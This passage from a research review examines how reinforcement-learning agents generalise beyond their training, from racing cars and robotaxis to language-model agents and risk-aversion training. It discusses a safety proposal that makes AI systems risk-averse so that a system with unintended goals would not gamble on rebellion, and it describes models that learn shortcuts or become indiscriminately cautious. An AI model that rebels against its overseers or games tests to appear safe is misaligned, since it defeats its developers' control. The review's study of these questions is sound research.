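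Old data also mattered on the fifth track, where the agent began with 5,000 varied samples from earlier tracks. In an early attempt without old data, its performance collapsed after a few moments, and the car drove as it had at the start of training.

The next table shows lap times on the fifth track, averaged over three training runs for each learned policy. MPC is model predictive control, another conventional method.

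| Driver | Training on the fifth track | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | None | 11.50 s |
| MAP | None | 10.97 s |
| Agent trained from scratch | About 50 minutes | 10.62 s |
| Agent trained on four tracks in turn | 15 minutes | 10.44 s |
| Agent trained on recordings from all four tracks | 15 minutes | 12.13 s |

After five minutes, one of the three agents trained on the tracks in turn had matched MAP, and after 15 minutes all three had beaten it. They were also slightly faster on average than agents trained from scratch, with less than a third of the practice on that track. Their total practice was no shorter, because the first four tracks took at least 40 minutes. Needing less practice on a new track matters in a competition, where teams can prepare in advance but have little time on the final track.

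The specialist still had the fastest single lap, at 9.94 seconds against 9.96. In one left-hand corner, it drove faster and closer to the edge of the track, while the agent with broader experience took a safer line. The broader agent may have learned to be slightly more cautious, but this comparison uses only each agent's best lap.

The experiment shows that an agent can adapt quickly to a new track and floor, but not that varied training was the reason, since no agent trained on only one earlier track for the same length of time. The lap times also start after five minutes of practice, so they do not measure how the agent drove when it first reached the concrete.

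### The argument against simulators

Siegert and colleagues trained on real cars partly because they expected randomisation to produce overly cautious policies. The corner calculation and the drone flights both support this, but the RoboRacer experiments do not test it because they include no lap times for a randomised policy on the real car.

Siegert and colleagues measured the real car's tyres and adjusted the simulator to fit, but none of the policies trained in it worked on the car. In simulation, about 60 per cent of the units in the successful agent's network were inactive, compared with about 18 per cent on the real car. They take this as a sign that the real environment requires a more complex internal representation. That would fit the idea that a simulator is a narrow environment, but the number of inactive units is an indirect measure of complexity.

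Trumpp and colleagues' simulator-trained policies did drive a real car of this kind without further training. Those policies use a laser scan, whereas Siegert and colleagues' network receives the car's position relative to a planned line and an estimate of the tyre forces. Errors in these inputs could partly explain the different outcomes, but the two projects also used different training algorithms and simulators.

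Simulated and real practice can also work together. *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026) tests this with a full-size racing car on an oval. The agent started with simulated driving and 11 minutes of data from the real car. The developers added more real data after each round of tests, and failures became less common as it accumulated. The paper concludes that the agent needed the simulated data to adapt so quickly with so little real driving.

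### Slowing down in unfamiliar states

An agent training on a real car can also damage it while learning. The agent needs to be careful at speeds it has little experience with, but not so careful that it never learns to drive fast. Stachowicz and Levine designed RACER for this problem in 2024. It uses CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, together with an estimate of what the agent does not yet know.

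The estimate comes from disagreement within an ensemble of value networks, each of which predicts a range of possible returns. RACER combines these predictions and scores each action by the lowest returns in the combined range.

For example, suppose that three networks predict a return of 10, while a fourth predicts an equal chance of 10 and 0, where 0 is the return if the car rolls over. Combined, the four predictions give a 12.5 per cent chance of 0. The average return is still high, at 8.75, but the worst 10 per cent of outcomes are all 0. An agent using CVaR would therefore avoid the action, even though only one network predicted a possible rollover.

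RACER applies the same test to a limit on the car's speed. The limit starts low and rises only when the combined prediction for slightly faster driving is good enough. At first, the agent has no data from high speeds, so the networks' predictions differ and the limit stays low. As the agent gains experience near the limit, the predictions converge and the limit rises.

On a small off-road car, RACER had two failures during training, compared with four for a standard algorithm. Two of the standard algorithm's failures happened above 2 metres per second, but none of RACER's did. RACER's final speed was also higher, at 3.32 metres per second against 2.92. These failure counts are very small, so simulation gives a better indication of the size of the effect. The table shows averages over five training runs.

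| Training method | Rollovers on flat ground | Final speed on flat ground (m/s) | Rollovers on bumpy ground | Final speed on bumpy ground (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without the uncertainty estimate | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without the rising limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

Caution during training did not make the final policy slower than the standard one. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that the value networks could estimate ordinary driving more accurately because they had fewer crashes to learn from. However, speed fell sharply when the objective was based on only the worst 5 per cent of outcomes or less.

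In these experiments, an unfamiliar state was one that the agent had not yet learned about on its training ground. The experiments did not test whether a fully trained policy slows down on a new kind of terrain. It would slow down only if the networks disagreed there, but networks trained on the same narrow data can make the same mistakes.

### Road vehicles in service

Self-driving taxis face a much wider range of situations than a racing car does. Most of what outsiders know about their training comes from the companies that run them, and Waymo has published the most relevant descriptions. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) explains that reinforcement learning during training uses feedback from Waymo's simulator and from the Critic, a system that evaluates driving.

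In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a model that generates simulated camera images and laser measurements. One simulation starts from a recording of a real event and continues with generated data as Waymo's software avoids a vehicle driving the wrong way. The company says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds. Generated scenes could add situations that random recordings leave out, such as rare junctions that may not appear even in 10,000 scenarios.

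In an August post, Waymo (2026) explains that it uses simulated traffic that responds when its car brakes or swerves, because replayed cars cannot react. The post draws on lessons from Waymo's first 200 million autonomous miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) notes that the benefit of simulated practice depends on the generated data matching reality, and that some experts are not convinced. A generator could produce thousands of wrong-way drivers who all move in the same unrealistic way, which would make the training set large but narrow.

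These descriptions show that a commercial driving system is trained partly with reinforcement learning and simulated scenarios, but they are not enough to explain an individual failure. Suppose a driverless taxi hits a car that pulls out of a side street. The training may have included no such cars, or only ones that stopped in time. But the taxi may also have failed to detect the car, its reward may have put too little weight on collisions, or the crash may have been unavoidable.

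A policy trained to imitate human drivers can fail for different reasons from one that learned by trial and error, and a commercial system may combine both training methods. Waymo's design also includes a separate safety check on the car's decisions while it drives, so a collision could involve an error in the learned policy, the check, or both.

To attribute an incident to a narrow training distribution, an investigator would need to know how often similar situations appeared in training, how the other drivers behaved in them, and how the system learned from them. The investigator could then replay the incident in simulation, changing one feature at a time. A stronger test would be to retrain the system on more varied examples, with the same method and amount of training, and check whether the failure disappeared in new versions of the scene. An investigator who has a public crash report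 but no access to the training data and the system can suggest a narrow training distribution as a possible cause but cannot distinguish it from other possible causes.

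## Language-model agents trained on few kinds of task

A language model can also work as an agent. It reads a description of a situation, writes an action such as a web search or a command in a text game, and reads the result. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning in a few simulated environments and then deploy them in many others, so the agents could fail in the same way as racing agents.

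A racing agent's network usually starts from random weights, whereas a language model has already learned to predict text from a vast range of sources. The language model can therefore often complete some tasks in an environment where it has had no reinforcement learning. To measure the effect of narrow training, an experimenter has to compare the model's score in a held-out environment before and after it trains elsewhere.

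The instructions also state the task in words, so much of the context is visible. A model told to "buy a red cotton shirt" does not have to infer the goal from rewards. But the rules of the environment can still be hidden. For example, the household game ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", whatever the mistake.

### Small gains in other environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one of five text environments and tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, a set of questions that require a search engine; TextCraft, which involves making items in Minecraft; ALFWorld, a set of household chores; and BabyAI, a grid world.

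Their training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times (eight here). To score an attempt, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the successes score about 1.73 and the failures about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing about which actions were better.

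The table shows the larger model's scores out of 100.

| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
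| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the larger model gained 41 points in its training environment but only 3.4 in the others, while the smaller model gained 51 and 3.3. Narrow training therefore slightly improved average performance in the held-out environments, where 28 of the 40 scores rose.

Some of the gains came from a shared skill, writing search queries. Training in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, but afterwards it searched for the key details.

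In the worst result, training in BabyAI lowered the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent came to depend on BabyAI's list of available actions, which WebShop does not provide. However, the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list cannot be the whole explanation. The scores are averages of eight attempts per task, so they do not show how much results would vary between training runs.

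Transfer was much stronger within an environment. When the larger model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

### A study in which other skills declined

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training mostly harmed performance on other tasks. They also used GRPO, but with Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Their environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated laboratory SciWorld.

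Llama almost never succeeded in SciWorld, and reinforcement learning alone did not change that. The team therefore first trained the model to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows success rates after this warm-up and after reinforcement learning in each environment.

| Training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
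|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after warm-up) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

All 12 held-out scores fell, by about 4 points on average. Similarity between the training and test tasks did not prevent this. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve finding and handling objects, but training in ALFWorld nearly halved the success rate in SciWorld.

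Part of the decline may be due to the model forgetting its recent training. A second set of runs started from a model that had no warm-up by imitation but had already trained in WebShop for 20 steps, which raised its success rate there from almost zero to 34.4 per cent. Training in ALFWorld then cut that rate to 15.2 per cent. Sokoban was the only environment in which neither starting model had trained. Scores there fell in all the runs that began with the warm-up, but rose slightly in the second set, from 12.5 to 14.0 per cent after training in ALFWorld and to 12.8 per cent after more training in WebShop. Liu and colleagues conclude that a warm-up protects the skills it covers but makes other skills easier to lose.

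This may also explain why the two studies disagree. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop scores of both Qwen models but lowered Llama's. The Qwen models could already complete some WebShop tasks and had no warm-up in this experiment, so they had no recent WebShop practice to forget. The studies also differ in model family and training length. Testing both families from the same kind of starting point would help separate these causes.

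### The kind and number of environments

Liu and colleagues found that training in SciWorld or Sokoban preserved other skills best. They attribute this to the long descriptions the agent must process and to tasks that require long plans. The evidence is weak because the four environments can differ in many other ways. Their measure of planning, average episode length, is also nearly the same in ALFWorld (42.0 steps) as in SciWorld (43.5 steps).

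They tested the first property more directly by adding irrelevant text to the descriptions in about half of the training episodes. A household scene might include a painted wall or a monitor displaying a shopping page. The combined held-out score rose in all six comparisons, by 6 to 33 per cent when calculated from the individual scores. This resembles domain randomisation, since the added text varies while the right action stays the same. But if the text comes from a held-out environment, as the shopping page would, the model also gets some exposure to that environment.

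Training in more environments did not reliably help in new ones. Xi and colleagues' larger model scored 38.3 in WebShop after training in TextCraft, but 23.0 after training in TextCraft and then BabyAI. The order of training also mattered, as training in BabyAI and then SearchQA led to a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order. Training on a mixture of all five environments worked well in all of them, but left no held-out environment for testing generalisation.

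*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B trained on 25,000 real contest problems with the same model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments, called induction, abduction, deduction and fuzzing. The model trained on synthetic problems did better on mathematics tests, which neither training set covered, and more often solved a programming problem at least once in ten attempts. The training sets differed in the source of their problems as well as the number of environments, so the variety of environments may not be the only cause of the improvement.

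### Risk aversion from small prizes to enormous ones

The task changed in these studies, but an agent's environment can also change only in how much is at stake. Such changes matter for a safety proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. Their *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026) suggests making AI systems averse to risking resources such as money and computing power, so that a system with unintended goals might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion.

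Developers cannot safely or cheaply train a system on real choices with enormous stakes, so caution learned from small ones would have to carry over. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-8B and hypothetical choices. The prompt tells the model that it has its own bank account and can choose between prizes for completing a task. The correct choice maximises the expected value of

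$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

where $x$ is the gain in dollars. Under this rule, a coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth about $38 for certain. The agent should therefore prefer a sure $40 to the coin flip, but it should still prefer a 75 per cent chance of $600 to a sure $5.

In one medium-stakes question, the first option has an 86 per cent chance of winning $28,000, and the second a 78 per cent chance of winning $890,000. Otherwise, either option loses $70,000. The second option has a much higher expected value, about $679,000 against $14,000. The rule ranks the first option higher because its formula penalises the loss so heavily that the choice depends almost entirely on which option makes the loss less likely.

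Training used prizes of up to $100. The final test raised the stakes by 98 orders of magnitude, to about $10^{100}$ dollars. Since no economy could pay such a sum, the prompt included an instruction to treat the figures as representing correspondingly large quantities of resources.

Zhang and colleagues compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate 1,000 worked answers.
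- Tie training did the same, but replaced 300 of the questions with ones where two or more options were equally good.
- Direct preference optimisation used 600 pairs of answers and taught the model to prefer the risk-averse answer to the one with the highest expected value.
- Activation steering changed the model's internal signals while it answered.

Before training, the model chose the safe option in about 2 per cent of the questions with astronomical stakes. The rate rose to about 70 per cent with either fine-tuning or tie training, 52 per cent with preference optimisation and 39 per cent with steering. The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives slightly different rates of 65 per cent for fine-tuning, 67 per cent for tie training and 46 per cent for preference optimisation.

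Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk aversion can carry over to enormous stakes, but not yet consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. Even their best models took the risky option about a third of the time. In an online discussion of the proposal, *risk averse ais*, one of its authors is also unsure whether training can make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse far outside the training range, but thinks it likely enough to be worth pursuing.

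None of the four methods is reinforcement learning by trial and error, so the experiment does not show how far caution learned that way would carry over. Qwen3-8B may also be an unusual starting point. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), it stayed close to risk-neutral as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million. Without special training, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5 per cent of a gamble's expected value to avoid the risk at the lowest stakes and about 15 per cent at the highest. The target rule is far more cautious than that, and under it a coin flip for $20 million or nothing is worth only about $69.

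### When the question looks different

A model could score well on these questions without learning the intended rule. When the prizes are large, it could do so by always choosing the option most likely to win something, just as an agent can do well in CoinRun by always running right. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, looked for such shortcuts by changing the form of the question. They repeated the low-stakes training on four newer models and compared it with a method called character training.

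In character training, developers write a description of the desired character, including statements such as "I am risk-averse". One copy of the model receives the description and acts as a teacher, and a second copy learns to give similar answers without seeing the description. This method also does not use reinforcement learning on task rewards. The practice questions covered 960 open-ended situations, from personal finance to charity, and excluded choices between two options with numerical probabilities.

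The table shows how often two of the models followed the target rule. In the last column, the right answer is to take a favourable gamble, so a low score means the model was too cautious.

| Model and training | Choice inside a larger piece of work | Choice made with a software tool | Chances described in words | Free choice of how much to risk | Favourable gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 26% | 57% | 19% | 11% | 100% |
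| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned on small prizes | 57% | 59% | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, character training | 97% | 100% | 97% | 86% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B, untrained | 70% | 36% | 97% | 8% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, fine-tuned on small prizes | 66% | 64% | 92% | 30% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, character training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Fine-tuning on small prizes made Qwen more cautious in most formats. But when the fine-tuned model could choose how much of a budget to risk, it usually risked all of it, in a very short answer. Qwen had usually risked everything before fine-tuning too, so the caution did not carry over to this format.

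On Qwen, character training worked much better than fine-tuning on small prizes, perhaps because its practice questions were more varied, though the training method also differed. The comparison is somewhat biased towards character training because the table shows the best of 12 versions for each model. On the smaller Gemma model, fine-tuning on small prizes did better on average.

Gemma-4-31B's perfect scores in the first three columns are misleading. After character training, this model refused every favourable gamble in the last test and typically risked none of its budget when free to choose. It had learned to avoid risk almost regardless of the potential gain, and would have seemed ideal on a test that rewards only caution. Character training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards to later ones, which was not intended.

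### Comparison with small control policies

As with racing agents, a language model's large improvement in its training environment is little evidence that it has improved elsewhere. Language models usually keep some skill in new environments, whereas Green and colleagues' specialist drones failed every attempt on unseen tracks. The two main studies of transfer used language models with at most 8 billion parameters, so larger agents may behave differently.

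Forgetting can be much milder than in the drone study, where an agent's success rate on a track fell to zero once training moved to the next track. Xi and colleagues' larger model scored 86.5 in WebShop and still scored 86.3 after further training in TextCraft. Liu and colleagues' results show that agents do not always retain their performance this well.

None of these studies measures how a language model's performance in new environments changes as the number of training environments grows from a few to thousands, as the CoinRun experiment did with levels. They also do not test whether regret-based curricula, which helped racing agents, would prevent goal misgeneralisation in language models.

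There is also no direct test of how the frequency of a hidden danger in training affects a language-model agent's caution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) studies a related case, in which the model receives the desired level of risk aversion as an input and has to handle levels between those used in training. The model therefore does not have to infer the context or extrapolate beyond the training range.

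An experiment closer to the slippery-corner calculation could give an agent a fast command that occasionally deletes a file and a slower one that never does. The agent could not tell in advance when the fast command was dangerous. One copy of the agent would be trained with the danger present in 1 per cent of tasks, and another with it present in 10 per cent. Testing both copies on the same tasks would show whether the training mix alone changes which command the agent prefers.
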